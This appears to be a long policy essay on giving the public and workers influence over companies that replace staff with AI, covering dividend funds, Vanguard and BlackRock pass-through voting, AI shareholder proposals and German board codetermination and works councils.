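The best thing about a fund is that the people it pays have to do very little. They do not need a job, so the payments can continue when the example company goes from 3,000 employees to 400. They also do not need to attend meetings, read reports or understand what an AI system did. If companies earn more because they employ fewer people, the fund's shares become more valuable as people's need for the fund grows. Rights that depend on a person's work or attention do not have this advantage.

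The money from a dividend also gives people some power, even if no vote comes with it. Someone with a second income can turn down a bad job, pay a lawyer or spend time organising a campaign. As customers, they can take their business elsewhere.

Power that comes from a payment lasts only as long as the payment does. If Anthropic paid laid-off workers for five years and then stopped, the workers might by then have given up looking for other work or moved house, and they would have no claim to a sixth year. They would also have good reason to avoid angering the company, whereas a worker with a union contract can criticise an employer and still demand to be paid.

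Payments might weaken the demand for stronger rights. Mint reports that technology leaders and Trump's officials hope public stakes will make AI more popular, and Trump said Americans are "gonna like it better." People whose accounts grow when companies cut jobs would have a reason to welcome the cuts. This effect is probably small at $1,000 a person, but it would be much greater with a fund large enough to replace wages.

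Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, argues that the companies' wealth already belongs to the public because the country helped create it, so the money is not a gift. Sanders makes a similar argument about the books, art and research that companies used to train their models. The distinction matters even if people disagree about how much the companies owe, because the public can demand money that it is owed.

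A fund could give its recipients that kind of claim if it had a fixed payout formula, the founder could not take back the principal, and recipients could sue when the fund failed to pay. Alaska's experience suggests that the formula needs as much protection as the principal. Even then, the recipients' right would cover only the money, not how the company uses AI.

Ownership of the shares could make some difference there. Anthropic's fund holds about 40,000 times the $2 million of stock needed to sue a listed PBC's directors over how they balance competing interests, but the fund belongs to the company it would be suing. If Anthropic gave the shares to independent trustees with a duty to the recipients, the trustees could apparently sue even without any votes, though the lenient legal test would still favour the directors.

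## Pass-through voting: letting fund investors direct the votes on their shares

Most of the proposed funds for sharing AI profits would pay people without letting them vote. Savers in index funds are already in a similar position. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the large American companies in the S&P 500, and its investors gain or lose as those shares rise or fall. But the fund owns the shares, so its managers normally cast the votes. Pass-through voting lets investors direct the votes on their portion of the shares.

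These votes matter for AI because shareholders elect the directors who oversee a company's AI systems. They can also ask a company to adopt a policy on AI or to report on how AI affects its workers. If savers directed the votes on their shares, millions of people would share a power that a few fund managers now hold.

### Who votes an index fund's shares

Vanguard manages money for about 50 million investors. The trustees of each Vanguard fund adopt a voting policy, and a specialist team applies it. According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026), Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies worldwide in the period its report covered.

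In 2026, Vanguard split this work between two teams. One follows Vanguard Portfolio Management's *Proxy Voting Policy for U.S. Portfolio Companies*, which rules out nominating directors or filing shareholder proposals. The fund therefore votes only on what a company's board or another shareholder has put on the ballot. The savers can't file a proposal either, because the fund owns the shares.

Vanguard began a programme called Investor Choice in 2023. It offers investors in eligible funds five ways to have their portion voted, which Vanguard describes on its website:

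- **Company Board-Aligned Policy.** Vanguard votes as the company's own board recommends.
- **Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused Policy.** Vanguard follows Egan-Jones, a proxy adviser (a firm that researches ballots and sells voting recommendations). Under this policy, Egan-Jones opposes environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly help the company earn revenue.
- **Glass Lewis ESG Policy.** Vanguard follows another proxy adviser, Glass Lewis, which under this policy generally favours more disclosure on environmental, social and governance issues.
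- **Mirror Voting Policy.** Vanguard votes the shares in roughly the same proportions as the company's other shareholders.
- **Fund Proxy Policy.** Vanguard votes the shares under the fund's own policy, as it does for everyone who makes no choice.

Someone with a Vanguard account logs in and picks one of the five. Vanguard applies the choice to all their participating funds, including funds that join the programme later, and the investor can change it at any time. People who hold Vanguard funds through another broker can usually choose on ProxyVote, a website run by the financial technology company Broadridge. Broadridge (2026) announced in March that they could make this choice right after voting shares they own directly. Since April, investors have also been able to ask Amazon's Alexa for a link to the sign-up page.

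None of this lets the saver vote on a single question. Suppose someone usually trusts company boards but wants Walmart to report on how AI affects its workers. The board-aligned policy would vote against the report if Walmart's board opposed it. The Glass Lewis policy might support the report but would also go against the boards' advice on many other questions. Vanguard's David Reiner defends the short list of policies in Governance Intelligence's *How pass-through voting is rewriting the rules of corporate influence* (2026), arguing that too many options would discourage people from choosing at all.

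He has a point about the workload. In the 2025 season, policies chosen through Investor Choice applied to nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 meetings. At two minutes per item, an investor who held all the participating funds would need about 467 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks, to vote on them all.

BlackRock's programme, Voting Choice, began with institutions such as pension funds in 2022 and later opened to some American households. Some of the institutions can apply a policy they wrote themselves, and others choose from 16 policies by the advisers Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis and ISS. In BlackRock's description of the four main options, only clients with a separately managed account, which holds shares for one client instead of pooling many clients' money, can also decide individual votes at companies they care about.

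### How many people take part

Vanguard (2026) announced in September that the number of participants in its voting programme had grown more than sixfold in a year, from 82,000 to 507,000. Most of that growth came from opening the programme to more people. The share of eligible investors who take part has hardly changed (Vanguard, 2025, 2026).

| Year | Eligible investors | Taking part | Eligible assets | Taking part |
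|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 (1.7%) | $35 billion | $0.63 billion (1.8%) |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 (2.0%) | $147 billion | $2 billion (1.4%) |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 (2.1%) | $264 billion | $9 billion (3.4%) |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 (2.3%) | about $4 trillion | $151 billion (3.8%) |

Vanguard counted eligible investors a few months before it counted participants, so the dates match only roughly. Its 2025 report also gives a second pair of asset figures for 2024, $132 billion eligible and $3 billion taking part, which would make that year's rate 2.3%. Neither problem changes the overall finding that about one in fifty eligible investors makes a choice.

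Many more investors say they would like to take part than actually do. In a Vanguard survey, 83% of investors thought fund managers should consider their preferences, and 57% were interested in taking part. But saying yes to a survey takes little effort, and many eligible investors may never have heard of the programme. Convenience also makes some difference. In 2025, investors who held their funds directly with Vanguard had signed up about 9% of their eligible assets, while those who held them through other firms had signed up 1.5% (roughly $3 billion of about $201 billion).

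Sebastian (2026), in *Vanguard expands shareholder voting service*, reported in November that Vanguard had added four more funds to the programme. Vanguard (2026) says it plans to include all its US equity index funds, which hold $6.4 trillion, by the end of 2027. If the participation rate stays the same, shares representing 96% of those assets will still be voted under the default policy.

BlackRock's clients use pass-through voting more than Vanguard's do. On 30 June 2026, BlackRock managed $8.79 trillion in index funds and accounts that hold shares. Of this, $3.96 trillion was eligible for Voting Choice, and clients with $923 billion, or 23% of the eligible money, were using it, compared with 3.8% at Vanguard. BlackRock doesn't report how much of the $923 billion belongs to institutions and how much to households, but institutions got access about three years earlier and have staff who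 work on voting. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that households want to vote.

Even at Vanguard, employers rather than savers choose the voting policy for funds in workplace retirement plans that join Investor Choice. Nearly 80 employers had done so by September 2026, for plans with more than a million members, up from just over 100,000 members a year earlier (Vanguard, 2025). Most of those million savers cannot be among the 507,000 participants. Employees who worry about AI at work may therefore have the shares in their retirement savings voted under a policy their employer chose.

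The average amount invested per participant also rose, from about $110,000 in 2025 to nearly $300,000 in 2026. Large accounts probably explain the increase. Vanguard (2026) said in the spring that employers' plans and state education savings plans had driven much of the year's growth.

### How many votes move

Suppose an index fund owns 8% of the example company, and holders of 0.25% of the fund's assets choose a policy. If the fund owns a fraction $f$ of the company and holders of a fraction $p$ of the fund choose, they direct a fraction

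$$m = f \times p = 0.08 \times 0.0025 = 0.0002$$

of the company's votes. That is 0.02%, or 200,000 votes if the company has a billion shares. The table repeats the calculation for higher participation.

| Share of the fund's assets whose holders choose | Share of the company's votes they direct |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.02% |
| 3.8%, Vanguard's rate in 2026 | 0.3% |
| 23%, BlackRock's rate on eligible assets | 1.9% |
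| 100% | 8% |

Fewer votes than this actually change, because some people choose the policy they would have had anyway. In 2026, the choices by value of assets were:

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Fund Proxy Policy (the default) | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
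| Mirror Voting | – | – | 0.5% | 1% |
| Not Voting (dropped in 2025) | 2% | 2% | – | – |

The decline of the Glass Lewis policy may reflect a change in which investors were included, rather than savers losing interest in social questions. One of the three funds in the programme in 2023 was an ESG fund, whose investors overwhelmingly prefer that policy, and Vanguard has since added much larger funds with a broader mix of investors.

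Wealth also affects the result, because votes are weighted by dollars invested. Among Vanguard's direct customers in 2025, the Glass Lewis policy accounted for 40% of the choices by people with less than $100,000 to invest there, but 13% of the choices by those with more than $5 million. Younger people also choose it more often. If Vanguard counted each person once, support for social proposals would probably be noticeably higher.

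### Would more choice lead to better decisions?

The case for pass-through voting is strongest when savers want different things. A single voting policy cannot represent both a retired investor who cares only about income and a 25-year-old who would accept a lower return to protect entry-level jobs. Letting each of them direct part of the fund's vote solves this problem and reduces fund managers' power over companies bought with other people's money.

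The case against pass-through voting is strongest when savers and fund managers want the same thing but the managers know more about how to get it. A manager with a large block of votes can study a company and warn its directors that they may lose their seats. Savers have little reason to do this work. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that keeps 1% of its money in one company has a $1,000 stake in that company. If a proposal that would raise the company's value by 2% passes, the saver gains $20 whether or not they studied it, and their own vote will almost never decide the result.

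Splitting up the manager's block could also help company boards defeat proposals that the manager would have supported. Suppose everyone in the fund that owns 8% of the example company chose policies in the same proportions as Vanguard's participants did in 2026. Suppose also that shareholders are voting on a proposal for the company to report on how AI affects jobs, which the board and Egan-Jones oppose and Glass Lewis supports. If the fund's own policy would have supported the report, voting choice cuts the fund's support from 8% of the company's votes to about 3%. If the fund's policy would have opposed it, voting choice raises that support from zero to about 1%.

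Vanguard did not support any of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it assessed at US companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance. For now, pass-through voting at Vanguard therefore probably adds a little support for AI proposals, but it could reduce support if Vanguard's trustees came to favor them.

Richard Gluckselig, a lawyer at the drug maker Regeneron, described another drawback to Governance Intelligence. Companies know their large shareholders and can talk to them before a vote, but if the votes belong to 2,000 holders instead of 20, a company has to find other ways to learn what they want. This burden is real, but it falls on managers who are used to settling matters privately with a few institutions, and a company that had to explain its use of AI to the public might explain it better.

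There appears to be no good evidence yet that voting choice has made companies perform better or treat people better. Vanguard reports how many investors sign up and which voting policies they choose, and its programme is only three years old. An effect would also be hard to detect while participants direct a fraction of a percent of a typical company's votes.

Experience with directly owned shares suggests that many savers would not vote even if they could. Households have historically voted far less than institutions. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports Broadridge data showing that households owned 6 billion more shares in the 2026 season than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more. These figures don't show overall turnout, but they suggest that household ownership is growing faster than participation.

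Pass-through voting takes less effort than ordinary voting because one choice lasts for years. Randall reports that more than 400,000 people had enrolled through the programmes in Broadridge's data by 30 June 2026. That is fewer than Vanguard alone reported in September, perhaps because Broadridge does not count everyone who signs up directly with Vanguard. Both totals are small compared with the tens of millions of people who use Broadridge's website to vote shares they own themselves.

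### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders have begun to ask companies for AI policies and reports but have won little support. In June 2026, holders of 86.14% of the votes at Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, rejected a proposal for a responsible AI policy (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026). The board had called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem." That month, Walmart's investors also rejected a request for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being (Reuters, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026).

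The Shopify vote was less lopsided among independent shareholders than the overall result suggests. The company's founder, Tobi Lütke, has far more votes than an ordinary shareholder, and the proposal's sponsors estimated that 26.7% of independent holders supported it. If Lütke and the other holders they did not count as independent all voted against it, this estimate and the overall result imply that those holders cast about 48% of the votes. The estimate comes from the losing side, but it is close to the average support for shareholder proposals on all subjects at US companies, which Randall puts at 27.9%. Pass-through voting would not have changed the outcome because of Lütke's voting power, which is also why Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders.

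Shareholder proposals on AI may win more support as investors become familiar with them. EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) lists AI and political spending among the topics that attracted attention in the first half of the year. Average support for political spending proposals reached a record 42%, according to Randall. But only corporate governance proposals, such as those for yearly director elections, had won a majority at US companies in the Russell 3000 index.

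A majority vote for a proposal would not necessarily force a company to act, because most American shareholder proposals are requests that the board can decline. Shareholders who object can vote against the directors at the next election, and Vanguard Portfolio Management's policy allows its funds to do this when a board ignores earlier votes. Directors are at risk of losing their seats only if enough large shareholders have the same complaint.

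The requests also tend to be modest. A report on the example company's AI hiring system would not by itself stop the company from using it. Electing directors who promised to suspend the system would give shareholders much more control, but a contested election is expensive, and those directors would also oversee everything else the company does.

### Why proposals became harder to file

Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, shareholders who meet certain conditions can add a proposal to the ballot that a company sends to investors. The company may exclude the proposal on certain grounds, one of which is that it deals with ordinary business, meaning the company's everyday operations. That exception could be important for AI, because a company can argue that its choice of software for screening applicants is an everyday decision.

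Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could safely exclude a shareholder proposal. In February 2025, the staff withdrew earlier guidance that had favoured shareholders and restated when the ordinary business exception applies. Companies then excluded many more proposals that season, according to EIN Presswire's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

In November 2025, the staff went further and largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports submissions fell 17%, from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. Other estimates of the drop are as high as 40% to 50%. Only about 7% of the proposals that reached a vote passed, half the rate of the year before, even though average support rose slightly.

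At first, the change made companies more careful. Without the staff's opinion, many put proposals on the ballot that they might once have challenged, particularly if they expected to win the vote. Later in the season they grew more confident about excluding proposals, although some shareholders sued. By the end, companies were on course to exclude proposals at the same rate as in 2025.

Shareholders who believe a company has wrongly excluded their AI proposal may now have to go to court. A large pension fund can afford a lawsuit, but a church or a small group of employees may drop the proposal. The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47% in a year, according to Broadridge. Weak support in earlier years probably contributed to the decline, along with the new rules.

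SEC leaders have questioned whether the rule should keep its present role, and further changes are possible. These would affect savers in index funds, even though they never file proposals. A saver who has chosen a voting policy that supports AI reports gains nothing from it if no proposal for one reaches the ballot.

### A vote that depends on savings

Shareholders of the example company keep their votes when it replaces staff, so under pass-through voting, a former employee who holds its shares through a fund can still direct the votes on those shares.

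But people need savings to have a vote, and most people save out of wages. Someone who loses a job to AI may have to sell their fund shares to pay the rent, and whoever buys the shares gets the votes. Many American adults already own no stock. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, share ownership will become more concentrated, and so will votes. A public fund could counter this by giving every citizen an equal stake and passing the votes through to them.

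Fund managers can also change the arrangement. Vanguard decides which funds take part and which policies to offer. In 2025 it dropped the option of not voting and added two others, and savers cannot add a policy of their own to the five on offer. Some American legislators have proposed requiring funds to let investors vote on every ballot item. That would give savers a firmer right, but critics in Governance Intelligence objected, much as Reiner did, that few people would use it.

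### Letting AI do the voting

The strongest practical objection to having investors vote on individual questions is that it takes too much time, but AI could remove most of that burden. Fund managers also have too many votes to consider. Vanguard voted on 35,871 proposals at US companies alone, and many managers have long bought recommendations from proxy advisers to cope.

Those advisers are losing influence because of lawsuits, new rules and political criticism, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). A manager that stops using them could turn to AI. The software company Tumelo already sells fund managers an AI tool that collects and analyses company information before a vote, according to its business partner BetaNXT (2026). Such a tool can help staff research a ballot without deciding the vote, but staff who have a few minutes for each proposal may approve whatever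 it recommends.

AI could align a manager's votes with the manager's own policy more closely than an adviser's standard recommendations do, but it could also make mistakes harder to find. A proxy adviser is a known firm with written guidelines, so a company or investor that disagrees knows whom to argue with. If a manager relies on a private AI tool, outsiders may see only how the manager voted. And if many managers use the same underlying model, they may all make the same error, a risk critics have long seen in relying on two or three advisers.

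Swatika Rajaram of Broadridge told Governance Intelligence that AI could eventually let investors design their own voting philosophy instead of picking one from a menu. An AI agent might ask a saver a few questions, write down the answers as instructions, read each ballot and vote accordingly. A saver who trusts boards but wants a report on AI and jobs could say so, an option that none of Vanguard's five policies offers yet.

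Such an agent would spare savers from reading 14,000 ballot items, but they would still have to set it up, and only 2.3% of eligible Vanguard investors have completed a much simpler task. If a fund manager gave everyone an agent by default and let it guess their wishes from their age or spending, recorded participation would reach 100% without any saver having made a decision.

The saver would also have to check that the agent followed its instructions. Suppose it gets 2% of 14,000 votes wrong at random, which is 280 votes. If the saver looks at 50 votes picked at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

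$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

That is a good result for an hour's work. But if the agent made mistakes only on the 10 AI proposals, the saver would almost certainly miss them, because the chance that a random sample of 50 includes any of those proposals is about 3.5%. Checking the AI votes separately would reveal the mistakes, but only if the saver thought to do so.

The makers of AI models have a stake in some of these votes. Anthropic and Google's parent company are both listed, so an agent built on one of their models might vote on its own developer's directors, or on a proposal to restrict the products the developer sells. Even if the developer rigged nothing, a slight tendency to find the company's arguments convincing could affect millions of votes. Companies have also begun to adapt to AI readers. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) advises them to consider how AI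 will interpret what they publish. This may lead companies to write clearer reports, or to word them to persuade software.

Savers who let an AI agent vote for them would therefore still be delegating, and the software's provider would take over much of the fund manager's role. This could still improve on the present menu, because a written instruction such as "support reports on AI and jobs" is specific enough to compare with the votes. If providers published every vote their agents cast and the instruction behind it, with savers' names removed, journalists and researchers could do the checking that few savers would do themselves.

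## Germany: worker seats on company boards and works councils

German employees have a say in their company because they work there, even if they own no shares. Under this right, known as codetermination, employees in larger companies elect some of the directors who oversee management. The number of seats they fill depends heavily on how many people the company employs. In almost any workplace with at least five employees, they can also elect a works council, whose consent the employer needs before introducing certain kinds of technology, including much AI software.

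### How workers get seats on the board

A German stock corporation has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay, monitors them and can dismiss them. The supervisory board also takes part in major decisions such as large investments and outsourcing, and many company charters set an amount above which it must approve an investment (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining 2020, *Labor in the Boardroom*). If the example company wanted to spend €50 million on AI systems to replace most of its staff, the supervisory board would probably consider the plan, but it probably would not consider the purchase of a €50,000 tool that rejects job applicants.

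In most small companies, shareholders elect the whole supervisory board. The *One-Third Participation Act* (2004) gives workers a third of the seats once a company usually has more than 500 employees. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives them half the seats in companies with more than 2,000. In a company with up to 10,000 employees, that normally means six of twelve seats, four for the company's own employees and two for trade union representatives. Mitbestimmungspraxis (2020), a series of reports on codetermination, put about 1,500 companies under the 2004 act and around 640 under the 1976 act.

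Workers with half the seats still have less than half the power, because the chair gets a second vote if a vote is tied twice, and the chair is nearly always someone the shareholders elected. On a board of twelve, the six worker directors therefore lose if all six shareholder directors vote together, but win if one shareholder director joins them. If workers had only a third of the seats, they would need three shareholder directors to join them.

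Supervisory boards often decide unanimously, so worker directors may have influence that the vote count doesn't show. They receive the same information as the other directors, and many also sit on the works council. They can learn about an AI project while management is still planning it. However, their legal duty is to the company, not to the people who elected them.

### What the 1994 reform revealed

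Companies with worker directors are mostly larger than those without, so comparing the two groups would prove little. Jäger and colleagues found a cleaner comparison in a change to German law. Before 1994, stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board however few people they employed, with an exception for small family-owned companies. The government wanted to abolish this requirement for every company with up to 500 employees, while the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. Under their compromise, stock corporations registered from 10 August 1994 would have no worker directors unless they grew past 500 employees, and older ones would keep theirs.

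The researchers compared companies registered in the two years before that date with companies registered in the two years after it. Since older companies might differ just because they are older, the researchers also ran a version that subtracted the same difference among limited liability companies (LLCs), whose rules did not change:

$$
\text{effect} = (y_{\text{older stock}} - y_{\text{newer stock}}) - (y_{\text{older LLC}} - y_{\text{newer LLC}}).
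$$

Here $y$ is the average of the outcome being measured, such as pay. The reform clearly changed who sat on boards. Workers held 29.9% of the seats at small listed companies founded before 1994 and 3.0% at those founded afterwards. Founders do not seem to have delayed registering to escape the rule, probably because the compromise came too late for them to plan around it. About half the companies in each group were still in business after 20 years.

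Worker directors made no detectable difference to pay. After adjustment for differences between workers, pay was an estimated 0.4% to 2.3% higher in companies with worker directors, and the main comparison rules out an effect above about 4%. American union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar workers outside unions. Worker directors also did not narrow pay gaps within companies or noticeably reduce staff turnover. About 9.5% of full-time staff left each year in companies without worker directors. The rate was less than one percentage point lower in companies with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

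Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had roughly 56% to 80% more fixed assets (such as buildings, machines and patents) per worker. These estimates are imprecise, and the true difference could be 10% or less. Total fixed assets were also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance. Even so, the data do not support the 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that codetermination would starve companies of capital. They reasoned that once a new factory is built and making money, workers with a say in the company can demand higher pay, so investors who expect this will not build the factory.

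Fewer than 7% of the newer stock corporations in the study had reached 500 employees. The study therefore mostly compares small companies that give workers a third of the seats with small companies that give them none, and it can't show the effect of giving workers half the seats in a company with 20,000 staff. But small companies are the relevant ones if AI shrinks workforces. Many of these firms were no bigger than the example company after its cuts, and letting their workers keep board seats did no visible damage.

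### Evidence from Norway and Finland

Norwegian employees can claim a board seat once their company has more than 30 staff. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) uses administrative records to study workers at companies with worker directors. These workers are paid more, and their pay is steadier when the company has a bad year. But their companies also tend to be larger and more unionised, and once size and union membership are taken into account, worker directors make little or no difference. A law that forced other companies to add worker directors would therefore probably not raise pay.

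Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. In a study with Jarkko Harju, summarized in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149. Because the staff numbers came from three years before the reform, companies could not affect the comparison by shrinking to avoid the rule. Both groups paid roughly 5% more than average for comparable workers in 1991. By 1997 this premium had fallen to about 2% in the larger companies and to nothing in the smaller ones.

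The researchers interpret this as a small positive effect on wages and a larger one on productivity. Finland was in a deep recession in the early 1990s, and larger companies may have coped with it better for reasons unrelated to the reform, though this is less likely because larger and smaller companies had followed similar paths before it. The Finnish law lets each company negotiate the form of representation with its staff, and many agreed to information-sharing arrangements that give workers little formal power.

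Jäger and Schoefer mention similar findings from France, which required worker directors in large companies from 2015 and has far more hostile labour relations than Germany. With Shakked Noy, they also compared national economies before and after 10 major codetermination reforms between 1960 and 2019. Wage growth, productivity growth and workers' share of national income did not change measurably, though 10 reforms are too few to detect a modest effect.

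### More capital per worker, when the capital is AI

The German result on investment suggests that worker directors are comfortable with new machines. Berthold Huber, who represented workers on Siemens's supervisory board, described the focus as "the long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations." New equipment usually made a plant more productive and harder to close, so it protected the jobs of the people who voted for him.

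AI systems that do those people's jobs are a different kind of investment. Capital per worker is a company's fixed assets $K$ divided by its number of employees $L$, and it rises when either number changes. Suppose the example company has €300 million of fixed assets and buys nothing. Its capital per worker still goes from €100,000 to €750,000 when it cuts its staff from 3,000 to 400:

$$
\frac{K}{L} = \frac{300{,}000{,}000}{3{,}000} = 100{,}000, \qquad \frac{300{,}000{,}000}{400} = 750{,}000.
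$$

In the German study, companies with worker directors employed, if anything, slightly more people than the others, so shrinking workforces probably do not explain their higher capital per worker. A study that found the same pattern in companies using AI would need to check whether shrinking workforces explained it. It might also miss much of the investment in AI, because a company that rents AI through the cloud records a running cost instead of a fixed asset.

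Worker directors faced with such a system might oppose it, trade their support for job guarantees, or vote for it because they expect to lose the business to a competitor otherwise. The German data end in 2014, so they cannot show which is most likely.

In the study, companies that produced 10% more value per worker paid about 0.7% more, and this link was about equally weak with and without worker directors. If it held for the example company, and value per worker rose 7.5-fold along with turnover per worker, pay would rise by only about 14% ($7.5^{0.067} \approx 1.14$). This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that a third of the board seats would not get even the remaining 400 employees a large part of the gains from AI.

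### From 3,000 employees to 400

The example company loses its worker directors in two steps. The table assumes that its supervisory board keeps 12 members throughout.

| Usual number of employees | Worker seats | Shareholder directors who must join the workers to win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 501 | 4 | 3 |
| 400, if registered since 10 August 1994 | 0 | – |
| 400, if registered earlier and not family-owned | 4 | 3 |

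Both laws refer to the number of people a company "usually" employs, so workers would keep their seats through a bad quarter but lose them if AI replaced enough employees for the long term. Management could therefore remove the worker directors by employing fewer people, without changing a law or persuading shareholders.

If the company made its cuts in stages, worker directors would still be on the board for most of them. They would hold six seats when it decided to cut from 3,000 employees to 2,000, and four when it decided to cut from 2,000 to 500. Only the last 100 job cuts would be decided without them. This would be an advantage during the cuts, but afterwards only shareholders would elect the supervisory board.

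The way the law counts employees creates another gap. Under the 1976 Act, a parent company's total includes the staff of every company it controls, but for the 500 threshold, the One-Third Participation Act includes a subsidiary's staff only if the parent has a formal control agreement with it or has fully absorbed it. In *II ZB 11/25*, the Federal Court of Justice considered a company with 290 employees and another 80 at a subsidiary. Staff at two related companies might have taken it past 500, but the court held that an alleged joint operation was not enough reason to count them. A company that spreads its workforce over several legally separate firms may therefore stay below the threshold without replacing any workers.

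That company had also become an SE, a type of company governed by European law. Jäger and colleagues note that a company converting to an SE keeps the worker representation it had before. This is usually a criticism of SEs, because a company that converts while small can grow without ever adding worker directors. But the same rule should also preserve worker seats when a company shrinks. If the example company had converted when it had 3,000 employees, its workers would apparently keep their six seats after it shrank to 400.

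### Seats that outlast most of the workforce

Companies registered before August 1994 show most clearly that board seats need not depend on a large workforce, because the One-Third Participation Act sets no minimum number of employees for them. Shareholders have challenged the cutoff date as arbitrary, but the courts have upheld it, including the Federal Constitutional Court in 2014. An old company cannot avoid the requirement by registering again as a new one. It could become an LLC with 75% of shareholder votes, but Jäger and colleagues found no company that had done this to remove its worker directors.

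The right has a lower limit, which the Federal Court of Justice set in *Alt-Aktiengesellschaft* (2012). The company had gone from three employees to two, and its supervisory board consisted of two shareholder representatives and one worker. Management announced that the worker's seat no longer had a legal basis. A shareholder with 50 shares went to court to defend the seat and lost. The court reasoned that worker directors represent the collective interests of a workforce, so an old company must have at least five employees for the right to apply, the same number the law requires for a works council.

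The court's reasoning implies that codetermination is meant to ease the subordination of employees who have to work under someone else's orders. On that view, a company that has replaced all its employees with AI doesn't need worker directors, because it has nobody left to give orders to. The law is concerned with people only while they work for the company, so it doesn't cover those the company has laid off or declined to hire.

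The codetermination law for coal and steel companies protects workers differently. The law, reproduced in the online collection Legislationline, normally applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees. If a company falls below that number, its workers keep their rights until it has failed to meet the law's conditions for six financial years in a row. A similar rule would give the example company's workers six more years on the board, which is long enough to oversee how the new AI systems perform but would not give them a lasting say.

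The same difficulty arises in laws that require only large employers to publish reports. Lawmakers could also base the thresholds for board seats on turnover, which does not change in the example company. This would keep the workers' seats on the board, but 400 people would then choose directors whom 3,000 used to choose.

### What a works council can do about AI

A works council represents the staff of one workplace. Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees can elect one wherever there are at least five permanent staff with voting rights, three of whom are eligible to stand. Employees must organise the election themselves, although a trade union with members there can call the first meeting. Many never organise one, and Jäger and Schoefer report that only about 40% of German workers have a works council.

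If the example company has a single site, its council shrinks from 21 members to 9 when the workforce falls from 3,000 to 400. Each council member then represents 44 employees instead of 143, so the remaining staff are better represented. Cuts on this scale can also trigger an early election, which is required if staff numbers have halved two years after the last vote.

The council's strongest power over AI comes from a rule about surveillance. An employer needs the council's consent to introduce technical devices for monitoring staff, and Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide on Berlin's business portal, confirms that this includes software. If the two sides can't agree, the employer has to wait for a decision from an arbitration board, which has a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from each side and can impose a compromise. The council can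 therefore delay a system and change how the company uses it, but can't block it forever.

German courts have interpreted the rule broadly. The law refers to equipment "intended" for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court requires only that the equipment be suitable for it, according to the law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). The employer's motives do not matter. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, gives an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet as examples of software that needed consent. Most workplace AI tools record who used them and when, so the rule should cover them too.

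#### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT until the company had negotiated with the council. The company had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT and published guidelines for its use, but had not installed the software. Employees opened it in a web browser, using private accounts that they paid for themselves.

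The court refused. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records and so could not use them to monitor anybody. The browser could track staff, but the company and the works council already had an agreement about browsers. The court also held that the guidelines governed how employees did their work, which an employer may decide alone, rather than how they behaved towards one another.

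A lower court made this decision in urgent proceedings, and it depends on unusual facts. The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought ChatGPT accounts for its staff and could see how they used them. But the ruling shows a weakness in relying on a surveillance rule to control AI. The rule requires the council's consent for a system that monitors workers, but may not cover one that handles insurance claims without any staff involved, because there is nobody to monitor, even though that system does far more to replace people.

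#### Hiring, dismissals and outside experts

Other parts of the Works Constitution Act fill some of this gap. An employer needs the council's consent for guidelines on selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss, and a 2021 amendment made clear that this also applies when the employer uses AI to help draw up the guidelines. The council could use this right against the example company's system for rejecting applicants, if the system applies general selection criteria. Applicants do not elect the council, but this would be one of the few ways anyone could speak for them before the company turns them down.

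The works council cannot stop the company from cutting 2,600 jobs. The company must discuss the cuts with the council, which can force it, through arbitration if necessary, to agree a social plan that compensates employees who lose out. These payments can be generous and make mass redundancies more expensive, but they do not give former employees a say in what the company does next.

Staff elected to a works council, like most savers in index funds, often lack the time and expertise to understand an AI system. German law gives councils a practical remedy. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a council can demand the documents it needs throughout a project and bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021, the law has assumed that an expert is necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The two sides still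 have to agree on the expert and the fee, so a reluctant employer can cause delay.

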